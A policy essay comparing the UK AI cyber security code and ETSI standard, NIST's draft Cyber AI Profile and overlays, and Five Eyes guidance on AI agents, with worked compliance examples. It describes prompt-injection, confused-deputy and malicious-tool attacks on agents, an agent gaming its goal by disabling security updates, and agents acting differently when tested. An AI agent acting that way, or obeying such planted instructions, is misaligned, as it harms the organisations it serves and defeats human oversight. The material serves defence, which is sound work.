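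In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI doesn't allow "must" except in quotations. A company can skip a "should" and still claim to follow the standard, but it can't honestly claim that if it skips a "shall" that applies to it. DSIT used the same distinction in the code and expects organisations that sign up to meet at least every "shall", though neither word creates a legal duty in the code or the standard.

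Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. Of the 15 provisions on human oversight, testing and monitoring, 11 contain only recommendations. These activities also need skilled people's time after the paperwork is done. A company could meet every requirement in the standard without hiring an independent tester.

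Some requirements also leave a lot to the company's judgement. System operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but they may take account of the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two hospitals with identical systems could therefore make very different choices and both comply. This flexibility is hard to avoid in a document meant for banks, councils and two-person start-ups, but it makes a statement of compliance weaker evidence of a system's security than a buyer might assume. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, Cadzow said that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are "secure by design", which goes well beyond what his committee's text can support.

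### Who has to do what

A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator builds one into its own infrastructure, runs it, or does either for a client under contract. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles. A firm that resells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the UK code.

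If a developer finds a threat it can't fix, it has to tell the system operators, who have to tell the people using the system. Developers also supply security updates, which operators pass on. Developers and operators have most of the duties because DSIT wanted to spare users, who can do little about a badly designed system. End-users (employees and consumers who use the AI) still have one duty in the European standard, which is to help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

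DSIT added the last group, "affected entities", after respondents said that the code overlooked people who feel the effects of AI without using it. But the definition covers those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Taken literally, it excludes a woman whose loan application an AI system rejects, and she is not an end-user either. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the wording went from the British code into the European standard despite the reviews in between. It could matter after an attack, when developers and operators should support both end-users and affected entities.

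### A retailer's chatbot

A furniture retailer that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries might pay a large AI company for access to a language model, write its own system prompt and connect the chatbot to its order database. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* uses a similar example, in which a small shop's chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The AI company is the model's developer. The retailer is both a developer and a system operator, because it has built a system around the model and runs that system.

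The standard doesn't list acceptable evidence. What follows is what an assessor could reasonably ask the retailer to show for three of the provisions.

Before signing the contract, the retailer has to carry out due diligence on the AI company (provision 5.1.2-7). As evidence, it could show a dated assessment listing the security questions it asked, the answers it got, the contract terms on incidents and data, and the manager who accepted the remaining risk. The same provision says the retailer *should* ensure that the AI company follows the standard, but a furniture shop has little power to insist on this. If the AI company won't confirm that it does, the retailer can still meet the requirement by recording the refusal and its own reasons for going ahead.

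The retailer also has to re-run evaluations on the model it intends to use (provision 5.2.3-3). The provision doesn't specify whether these are the AI company's published tests or the retailer's own. The retailer would learn little about its order database by repeating a general test of the model, so a good assessor would probably want to see tests of the chatbot. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and try to get someone else's address, or place hidden instructions in a product review that the chatbot reads. The evidence would be the test cases, the results, the pass mark and the exact version of the model.

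The version matters because the AI company may replace the model without any visible change to the retailer's chatbot. The old test results would then describe a model no longer in use. Developers *should* offer previews and separately numbered versions, treat a major update as a new model, and test it again. Since these are recommendations, the retailer would do well to put them in the contract.

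Once the chatbot is running, the retailer has to log system and user actions (provision 5.4.2-1). A policy document would be weak evidence that it does so. The retailer could show this more convincingly by reconstructing one conversation from the previous month, including what the customer typed, which order the chatbot looked up and what it answered. The retailer would also have to show who can read the logs and how long it keeps them, since they contain personal data. Analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended, so a retailer that stored every conversation but never read any would meet the requirement, and might not learn of a leak until a customer reported it.

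### Conformity assessment, uptake and cost

Sotiropoulos left verification out of his guide because standards bodies write separate documents for it. The European standard already refers readers to ETSI's verification document, TS 104 216, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development in January 2026. Without an agreed method, two assessors could reach different conclusions about the retailer's file. Some respondents to the consultation asked for a certification scheme, but the government had already decided against creating one because it wanted industry to lead any such scheme and thought international agreement on the requirements should come first.

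The government's main survey evidence dates from before the code, so it can serve as a baseline but not as a measure of uptake. IFF Research surveyed 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, and found that 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI and another 13% weren't sure. Their systems weren't necessarily insecure, because general security measures also protect AI systems, and some of the businesses said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. Still, DSIT reasonably took the finding as a sign that many companies hadn't thought about AI security. It promised to monitor how many organisations took up the code and whether it worked.

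There have been a few signs of official interest since then. *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, has an appendix that maps ETSI's work to CyFun, a framework of basic security measures that originated in Belgium. One of its worked scenarios is a government department building a public chatbot. In Britain, DSIT was trying to raise awareness of the European standard in early 2026 and planned to update its own code to match. Adoption in Estonia and Slovenia is weaker evidence, because national standards organisations must adopt European standards whether or not any local company wants to use them. None of this shows how many businesses have changed what they do.

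There are just as few figures on cost. DSIT asked organisations whether the requirements would have financial or other effects on them, and 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few gave figures. DSIT replied that, in its view, a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may well be true of a single serious attack, but a company has to multiply the damage by the chance that an attack will happen and that these measures will stop it. DSIT published no such calculation in its response. The added cost may be small for a bank with a security department, but *A review of the UK government AI security guidance*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the example controls in the implementation guide may be difficult for smaller organisations, especially start-ups that sell AI tools.

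### Why Britain chose a voluntary baseline

Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory straight away. They worried that a voluntary code would help companies that already take security seriously, but that careless ones could ignore it. DSIT listed compulsory requirements as a "frequently cited" theme among the 28 people who explained why they disagreed with its choice of policy. It used that label for any theme raised by at least 15% of those answering a question, so the exact number is unclear and could be as low as five.

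DSIT gave several reasons for waiting to regulate. It wanted to understand the evidence better, and it thought Britain should first build international agreement, because AI companies sell across borders. It also wanted flexible principles that could change with the technology. Finally, it cited the 80% support for its plan. That figure is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks, because the question was whether respondents agreed with a voluntary code and a global standard. Someone who wanted both now and a law in three years could have answered yes.

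DSIT also hoped that AI companies would compete on security, using the code to show customers that they were more secure than their rivals. That only works if customers ask about security, and in the IFF survey, 39% of businesses expected no particular security features from AI companies and a further 33% were unsure. DSIT's answer is that these buyers need a list of reasonable expectations, which the code provides. I expect this to help most where a large buyer, such as a health service, copies the provisions into its contracts, since a small firm choosing between two chatbots will probably decide on price.

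Britain has tried this approach before. In 2018 it published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, and ETSI turned that code into a European standard in 2020. Parliament then passed a law to make some of the requirements compulsory, and DSIT now presents that law as one of its main achievements in technology security. The voluntary code gave legislators a tested text that manufacturers already knew. But the law didn't take effect until April 2024, more than five years after the code, and it covered only three of the code's 13 guidelines.

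## NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays

NIST is adapting its existing guidance to cover AI, whereas Britain wrote a new code for AI security. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and a series of overlays will adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls. Many American organisations already use both documents. NIST began work on the profile and the overlays in 2025 and hasn't finished either.

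Industry asked for this approach. In slides for an April 2025 workshop, NIST (2025) listed "Don't re-invent wheel" among the early feedback. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, the group had told NIST that advances in AI don't necessarily require fundamental changes to how organisations handle cyber security. Companies that have already paid for staff, software and audits to follow NIST's documents would probably rather NIST added to those documents than replaced them.

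### The Framework and the catalogue

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to aim for, such as knowing which services it depends on. NIST calls these outcomes subcategories and groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each organisation decides how to achieve them, so a bank and a bakery can both use the Framework, though the bank will do far more under each function.

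SP 800-53 is much more detailed, with about a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control). Each has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the access they need. Many controls contain blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST has also put together starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage.

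FIPS 200, a federal standard, requires federal agencies to choose controls from this catalogue. Private companies don't have to use the catalogue unless a contract requires it. NIST derived SP 800-171, which is used in US defence contracts, from the same catalogue.

NIST also publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches the Framework's outcomes to the catalogue's controls. In principle, a security manager can use it to turn a broad aim into a list of things to do.

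### How to read the Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) discusses what AI changes about each of the framework's 106 outcomes. Two of the nine authors were at NIST and seven were at MITRE. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, which comes before the agency's usual first public draft.

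The three focus areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, cover protecting AI, using it for defence and resisting attackers who use it. Secure includes the AI system's suppliers, its training data and the other systems it relies on. Defend includes uses such as spotting unusual behaviour on a network or deciding which systems to restore first after an attack, and the risks of using AI in these ways. Thwart deals with personalised phishing, malware that AI has rewritten to get past virus scanners, and AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. The areas overlap on purpose. For example, a company that uses AI to sort its security alerts also has to protect that AI, because an attacker who could manipulate it could hide a break-in.

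The tables fill about 70 pages, with a row for each outcome. One column has general advice, and each focus area has its own column with a proposed priority, considerations and references to other documents. The Defend column sometimes also lists ways AI could help achieve the outcome. Readers can skip what doesn't apply to them, so a firm that uses no AI could go straight to the Thwart column.

A priority of 1 (high) means that an organisation should normally deal with the outcome first, and 2 (moderate) means it comes next. Megas and colleagues use 3 ("foundational") for outcomes that are important but less urgent, and they stress that it doesn't mean low priority. They call the ratings "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust them.

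The table uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where AI changes nothing. Encrypting a model's weights, for instance, is no different from encrypting any other stored data. The first eight rows cover governance, and only one of them, on how much risk to accept, has specific advice in the Thwart column. That is understandable, since attackers' use of AI has little effect on how a company governs itself. But another of the eight, on the needs of stakeholders, has a Thwart priority of 2 with only the stock phrase beside it, although the Cyber AI Profile says it will give a reason for every priority of 1 or 2.

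Megas and colleagues deliberately don't define AI, so that the Profile will stay useful as the technology changes. Their examples include search engines, expert systems and decades-old methods of finding the shortest route. Some of their general claims don't hold across this range. For example, they write that "AI output is unpredictable", which is a fair warning about a chatbot but wrong for a program that plans lorry routes by fixed rules.

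### Overlays for five uses of AI

While the Profile helps managers decide what to aim for, the overlays are for the people who have to configure and check systems. An email to the project's community of interest, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, traces the idea to feedback at the April 2025 workshop. In August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for five use cases:

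- using generative AI, such as an assistant that runs on a large language model
- using predictive AI, for example to assess credit applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* (COSAiS is the project's original acronym) argues for reusing the SP 800-53 catalogue. An AI system's security depends heavily on the computers it runs on, and many organisations already have people and procedures for applying the catalogue's controls and checking that they work.

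NIST's outline of the overlay for predictive AI, issued in January 2026, includes two example systems (NIST, 2026). One predicts when equipment will fail, using the organisation's own data. The other screens job applicants' CVs, so anyone who applies can supply its input. Either could run on the organisation's own computers or in a supplier's cloud.

NIST starts with the attacks in the 2025 edition of its classification and looks for controls that could counter them. It then checks which of those controls are already in the moderate baseline and adapts them to AI. In the outline, NIST works through 11 controls and lists another 48 as candidates, including differential privacy and automatic voltage regulation.

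In this method, NIST assumes that the organisation has already put the whole moderate baseline in place, which is nearly 300 controls and enhancements. That suits a federal agency, but a 20-person company that has just bought an AI tool would need years of work to reach that starting point. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

### From one outcome to one control

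A water company that uses AI to maintain its pumps would fit NIST's first example. Sensors send readings to a model, the model predicts which pump will fail next, and the software orders a repair. The company later updates the model with what the engineers found.

The Framework's outcome GV.OC-05 is that an organisation understands and communicates which services and capabilities it depends on. The Cyber AI Profile treats this outcome differently in each focus area.

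| Focus area | Proposed priority | Considerations in the draft Profile | What the water company might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Identify business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the teams concerned; make sure users can recognise mistakes and know what to do about them | Record that pump repairs depend on the model, and teach engineers when to question a prediction |
| Defend | 2 | Identify defences that rely on AI, and protect them with human checks and confidence thresholds | Have a person review any security alert that the AI sorter is unsure about |
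| Thwart | 3 | Standard cyber security practices apply | Nothing extra |

The general column adds backup plans. The company could keep a fixed inspection timetable, for example, to use if engineers stopped trusting the model.

The same row lists five controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, on subjects such as external services and supply chain risk, but none is among the 59 controls in the overlay's outline. Megas and colleagues copied the control numbers from the existing crosswalk, which has nothing to do with AI, whereas NIST chose the overlay's controls to counter particular attacks. Most of the five are also general management controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has. Still, the water company can't simply follow the references from the Profile to the overlay. Someone has to work out which technical controls its dependence on the model requires.

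RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, would be a sensible choice. The ordinary control requires an organisation to scan its systems for flaws but lets it decide how often. In the overlay, NIST says the organisation should scan when it first deploys the AI system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals it chooses after assessing the risk. The last requirement still leaves some of the decision to the organisation, but the other two are useful because a routine monthly scan could miss a flaw introduced by a model update between scans.

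NIST also added a note that ordinary scans may miss parts of AI systems, such as machine learning frameworks and specialised libraries that change often. The water company would need to check that its scanner covers them.

According to the outline, RA-05 is relevant to two kinds of poisoning in the attack classification, but this is only partly convincing. A scan might find a vulnerability that would let an intruder alter the model file. It wouldn't detect someone tampering with a sensor to make a failing pump look healthy, because the false readings would arrive through the normal route and the model would learn from them at its next update. To address sensor tampering, the company would need other controls in the outline, such as checking inputs and monitoring the model's behaviour.

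RA-05 is also the only one of the 11 worked controls for which NIST changes a parameter. For the other ten, it only adds explanation, and it doesn't rewrite the requirement in any of them. For AC-06, least privilege, NIST says that the rule applies to AI agents and automated services as well as people, and suggests giving each its own identity. An assessor would have trouble failing a company for ignoring an explanation. The overlay would still add some requirements, because six of the 11 controls aren't in the moderate baseline.

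### What participants asked for

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) includes public feedback at most stages, from the concept paper to the first public draft. In August and September 2025, NIST held a working session on each focus area. Anyone interested in the overlays could also join a Slack channel to talk to NIST's investigators and comment as the work went on. This is quicker than waiting for a formal draft, but it favours people whose employers let them take part during working hours.

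NIST then held a workshop on the preliminary draft on 14 January 2026. It counted more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and the public comment period together. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance, consistent terms, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and opportunities to use AI in defence among the main themes. Participants also wanted a stable Profile and specific guidance with examples of use.

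In a blog post about the workshop, NIST reported that participants asked it to avoid overly specific guidelines because the technology changes so fast. They also asked for worked examples, more on AI agents, and practical help for smaller organisations and those struggling to keep up with AI. These requests conflict, because a detailed example of how to secure an AI agent may be out of date in a year but is probably what a small firm most needs. Dividing the work between a general Profile and detailed overlays is a reasonable answer, provided NIST publishes the overlays.

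The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted NIST to say more about how AI agents prove their identity, especially when they deal with each other without a person involved. The Hacking Policy Council, another group run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, asked NIST to separate security flaws from problems such as bias and invented answers, because organisations find, fix and disclose the two in different ways. It also wanted NIST to support bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for problems specific to AI.

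### Dropping the priorities

NIST held three more online sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026. According to the invitation (NIST, 2026), each was open to the public and had room for 500 people. The second covered AI agents and "zero trust", the practice of checking every access request, even those from inside the network.

Before the first session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed removing the priority ratings. NIST reasoned that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, may go out of date quickly, and could clash with the ratings in another Profile that an organisation uses. It also said that a security team might struggle to get money for something rated 3. NIST pointed out that ratings are optional and that its Profiles for satellite navigation and hybrid satellite networks don't include them.

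NIST said that feedback had led it to this option, but the requests it listed were for different terms, another level, better definitions and a clearer method, not for removing the ratings. Removing them would solve the problem of unclear ratings but leave a small organisation with 106 outcomes and no suggestion of where to start. Megas and colleagues had themselves said the purpose of such Profiles was to prioritise outcomes for a specific context. NIST also listed the option of showing how much AI changes each outcome, on a scale from minimal to substantial. That might have been a better compromise, because it depends less on the kind of organisation and would still show readers where their existing measures are most likely to fall short.

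NIST also proposed replacing "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous, with a statement that no AI-specific considerations had been identified. The new wording is more candid, since failing to find such considerations doesn't prove that there are none. But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase would still say that an organisation's existing cyber security activities are sufficient for AI. NIST chose that definition over one that would have reminded organisations to check that their usual safeguards cover AI components.

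NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session on usability covered responsibilities, suppliers and format. NIST favoured naming the roles that matter for each outcome: developers, deployers, those who govern the organisation, and end users. Auditors could then see that every responsibility was assigned to someone, although NIST acknowledged that fixed roles might not match how organisations divide work. It also planned to publish the final Profile as an Excel workbook alongside the PDF, so readers could filter the tables.

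Commenters disagreed about an "AI bill of materials". A software bill of materials lists a product's components so that buyers can check them for known flaws. An AI version would also cover models and data. Some commenters thought auditors needed it, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST leaned towards including it as a supplement to the existing lists and suggested 14 possible entries, among them the sources of training data, the system prompt and a way to confirm which model is running. Buyers would find this useful, but AI companies may well resist, because many treat their training data and system prompts as trade secrets.

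NIST's papers for the two sessions group comments by theme but don't show who made each point or how many others agreed, so it is hard to judge how much support any of these proposals had. DSIT's percentages for the British code were imperfect, but they at least showed the rough balance of opinion.

### No new drafts by early December 2026

NIST seems not to have published a later draft of either project. In mid-November 2026, the page for the Profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". ExecutiveGov had reported that NIST planned to publish the first public draft in 2026.

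The overlays are also late. NIST had planned to issue drafts of an overview and the overlay for predictive AI, the longest-established kind, by the end of June 2026. On 2 December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. Generative AI and developers were to come next, and agents, the kind of AI that participants were most anxious about, were to come last. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

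NIST has not moved quickly, even though it builds on existing documents. Britain's code went from public draft to European standard in 19 months, while the Profile had no full public draft 22 months after its concept paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British code covers only AI security and the Profile also covers the use of AI by defenders and attackers.

### Too many frameworks

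Reusing existing guidance saves the most effort for organisations that already follow NIST's documents. A federal agency can add AI to its existing assessments, with the same staff and much of the same paperwork. A company that has built its security around ISO standards gains less. One with no security programme gains very little, because NIST assumes that readers of the Profile and overlays already have one.

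NIST's own publications are also getting harder to tell apart. The programme for its January workshop (NIST, 2026) included a panel on eight other AI and security projects, among them a profile for secure software development, work on identities for AI agents and the AI Risk Management Framework. That framework covers the responsible use of AI in general and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to explain more clearly how its frameworks work together, which suggests that even specialists find this difficult to understand.

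The Profile and the overlays draw on NIST documents that are being revised, so they may need to change too. The roles that NIST proposed for the Profile come from version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 under the name SI Risk Management Framework. The overlay outline cites attacks by their numbers in the 2025 classification, and NIST is taking comments on a replacement for that classification. If the numbers or definitions change, someone will have to check every control that refers to them.

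The overlap is even greater outside NIST. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, published its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* on 1 September 2026. The crosswalk maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, which makes up to 1,275 combinations to keep up to date. The burden on any one company is smaller, because the 25 include the EU's AI Act and other documents that many organisations will never need. But a firm that sells AI tools to American agencies and European banks might have to comply with several of them, and a crosswalk could save it from assessing the same safeguard separately for each one.

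A match in a crosswalk means only that someone thought a control was relevant to a risk. In NIST's January outline, for example, denial-of-service protection is listed with the attack number for model extraction. Denial of service and model extraction can both involve a flood of queries, but a system that stays online throughout the flood may still be answering someone who is copying the model.

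## The joint guidance on AI agents of May 2026

NIST left its overlays for AI agents until last, but six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries have already given advice on agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or use agents, and it deals mainly with agents that run on a large language model. Its main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

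### Who led, and what co-signing means

The six agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the NSA from the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

Australia seems to have led the work. The Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright, and the NSA (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both say in their announcements that they joined the Australians. The research firm Forrester calls the guidance "ASD-Led" in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. But the text calls all six "authoring agencies", so outsiders can't tell who drafted which part.

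The agencies call co-signing "co-sealing". CISA (2023) used the term for the 23 organisations that signed the 2023 guidelines on developing AI systems, and the NSA used it in 2026. A co-signing agency tells organisations in its own country that it endorses the advice, but it may have written much of the text or very little. For example, the Canadian centre announced a series on routers, firewalls and similar devices as the first guidance it had written that its Five Eyes partners "jointly endorsed" (*Five Eyes publish series to sound alarm on cyber security threats*).

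*Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines who signs such documents, using nine joint advisories, which are warnings about particular threats, that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025. Forty-one agencies signed at least one. CISA and the FBI signed all nine, while the Australian and British agencies each co-signed with 38 of the other 40 at least once. The sample comes from CISA's archive, so it probably exaggerates the American role. The paper also counts every signature equally, so its figures show which agencies sign together but not which did the work.

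Like other guidance, the joint text isn't binding, and the agencies disclaim liability for losses that result from relying on it. It gives a bank with offices in Sydney, London and New York one set of advice instead of three, but it also hides any disagreement between the agencies. If one agency had wanted a stricter rule on payments, for example, readers couldn't tell.

The agencies had already published joint papers on AI. One from 2024 covered the secure deployment of AI systems, one from May 2025 covered the data used to train and run AI, and one from December 2025 covered AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the May 2026 text as the first joint guidance on securing agents. In June, the Five Eyes agencies issued a joint statement on how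 AI is speeding up cyber attacks.

Industry had a smaller visible part in the May guidance than in the British code or NIST's Profile. The agencies mention no public consultation on a draft. When CISA (2026) announced the finished text, it invited readers to comment through an anonymous survey.

### Five groups of risks

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case.

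Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust this agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them.

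Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without checking what the component can access, and an attacker takes it over. The agent should check its authorisation with each request, but it relies on decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Because nothing separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker moves on to those.

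Behaviour risks are those in which an agent does something its owner didn't expect. In the agencies' example, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both and deletes evidence that investigators might need. This example is odd because the agent did what it was told and the fault lay mostly in its permissions. A better one appears later in the same part of the guidance, where an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

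Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the guidance's example, separate agents plan a task, look up information and carry out the work. A small flaw makes them keep revising the plan and passing unclear subtasks to each other until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents fail and produce false information, which others accept. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. Sensitive data leaks, although no single bug caused the whole failure. The agencies also warn that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and tend to favor persuasive ones, so an attacker may need little more than a well-written description to get a malicious tool chosen.

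The last group, accountability risks, concerns the difficulty of working out afterwards what went wrong. For example, several agents might together approve payments or update records and get the result wrong. Because each agent made only a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, the organisation can't establish which agent or design choice caused the error, or show a regulator that it followed the rules.

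In three of the five examples, the organisation had given an agent more access than it needed, which helps explain why so much of the advice concerns permissions. In the accountability example, by contrast, every agent has a narrow role. Dividing work between agents limits the damage any one of them can do but makes mistakes harder to trace.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies list more than 100 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They don't rank the practices, and unlike the European standard, they don't separate requirements from recommendations. A small company would have to decide for itself where to start.

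Each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates, which prove to other systems that a request came from that agent. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it. If ten agents share one key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them, and investigators can't tell from the logs which agent did what. Similar problems arise when an agent uses an employee's login.

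Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access it needs for its task, and only while it is doing that task. The agencies want organisations to replace permanent passwords and keys with temporary ones that expire when the task is finished. A central system should check the agent's identity and permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts. Agents should also be unable to increase their own permissions. These requirements are stricter than those usually applied to employees, who may keep the same access for years. Frequent checks are also more practical for software than for people, who would find it tedious to prove their identity hundreds of times a day.

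A person should approve any high-impact action before the agent carries it out. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker who had misled the agent about an action could also persuade it that the action didn't need approval.

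The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well for high-stakes actions. Agreement among agents may be weaker protection than it sounds, because one hidden instruction could fool them all if they run on the same model. NIST's classification identifies the same weakness in using a second model as a filter.

The agencies recommend that organisations log the prompts an agent receives, the tools it uses, what it stores in memory, its reasoning, its decisions and its actions. Agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can become huge and repetitive, with little useful information. They recommend storage-efficient logging and a combination of automated analysis and human review, but don't specify how long to keep the records or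 which to delete first.

The agencies advise organisations to start an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks with a restricted set of actions. An organisation can give the agent more access and independence if evaluations go well, and should take them away if they don't. It should also be able to return to an earlier version of the agent. The agencies would rather organisations put resilience and reversible actions ahead of efficiency.

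The guidance is unclear about how far organisations can expand their use of agents. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should "only" use agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but in the conclusion they describe such tasks as a starting point. They also give advice on high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. When ASD (2026) repeated the advice in July, it followed the looser version, recommending lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Most of the agencies probably mean this too, but a cautious compliance officer could reasonably read the May text as a ban on using agents for anything sensitive.

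Evaluations are an unreliable way to decide when an agent is ready for more responsibility. The agencies write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible", and that agents may behave differently when tested. A good record on harmless tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave with access to money. Gradual adoption still limits the damage while the organisation learns, but it doesn't show when the organisation can safely relax its precautions.

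### A procurement agent

Suppose a university has an agent like the one in the agencies' first example. It reads contracts and approves payments, and it has the wide access the finance office gave it on the first day. The agencies don't list the permissions they would remove, but their recommendations are specific enough for the university to work out most of them.

| What the agent can do now | What it would keep | What would need a person |
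|---|---|---|
| Read every contract | Access to the contract behind the invoice it is handling, until it finishes | Any permanent increase in access |
| Edit contracts | The ability to draft a change | Every change to a signed contract |
| Approve and release payments | The ability to prepare a payment with the order and invoice attached | Every payment at first, and later at least every large or unusual one |
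| Change suppliers' bank details | Nothing | Every change |
| Send email to anyone | Routine messages to registered suppliers, from its own account | Any message that commits the university to something |
| Delete or edit logs | Nothing | Any request to delete a record |
| Pass its access to other agents | Nothing without approval, a record and an expiry date | Each new arrangement |

The university could also divide the work between two agents. The first would read invoices and contracts, which could contain prompt injections because outsiders write parts of them. The second would enter payments in the finance system but would accept only an amount, a supplier number and an order number from the first. Instructions hidden in an invoice could then not reach the second agent directly.

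An attacker who took over one of the agent's minor tools would now get temporary access to one contract and the ability to propose a payment. They couldn't release the payment or redirect it by changing a supplier's bank details. They might still propose a payment on a convincing false invoice, and a busy finance officer might approve it. The approval screen should therefore show her the original order and the bank details from the finance system, not just the agent's summary, which the attacker may have written.

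Read strictly, the "only low-risk" rule would exclude even this smaller agent, because contracts often contain confidential prices. The university could instead limit the agent to matching invoices with orders and reporting differences. That would save less time but may cover most of what the finance office needed. The agencies also suggest asking whether a process could be simplified or dropped before giving it to an agent. For example, a university that requires four signatures for small purchases might do better to require only one.

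### Whether people can keep up

Human approval is slow, and speed is one of the main reasons to use an agent. If the university receives 400 invoices a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people. The reviewers would probably start approving invoices without reading them. The university would then pay for human review but get little of the benefit, and its records would give the false impression that someone had checked every payment.

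The agencies recognise part of this problem in the May guidance, where they write that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Britain's NCSC made the same point in its own summary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The agencies recommend saving human attention for the actions that matter most. They say organisations should classify actions by their likely impact, the chance of something going wrong and whether the result can be undone. If only one invoice in 20 needed a person, the university's 20 hours would fall to one.

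The agencies give no method for setting that threshold, and attackers can stay below it. If every payment above £5,000 needs approval, a thief can request several payments of £4,900. The university would also need a limit on the total paid to each supplier, and alerts for new suppliers or unusual patterns. The agencies recommend monitoring for unusual behaviour and limiting how much an agent can do, which would help, but when they discuss approval, they mostly consider actions one at a time.

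Britain's NCSC went further in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it distinguished three arrangements for human oversight. People can approve actions in advance (human in the loop), watch and step in when necessary (human on the loop), or leave the agent to work without review (human out of the loop). The right choice depends on what could happen if the agent did something unexpected. The NCSC also suggested running experiments during office hours at first, when more people are around to watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the safeguards have proved effective.

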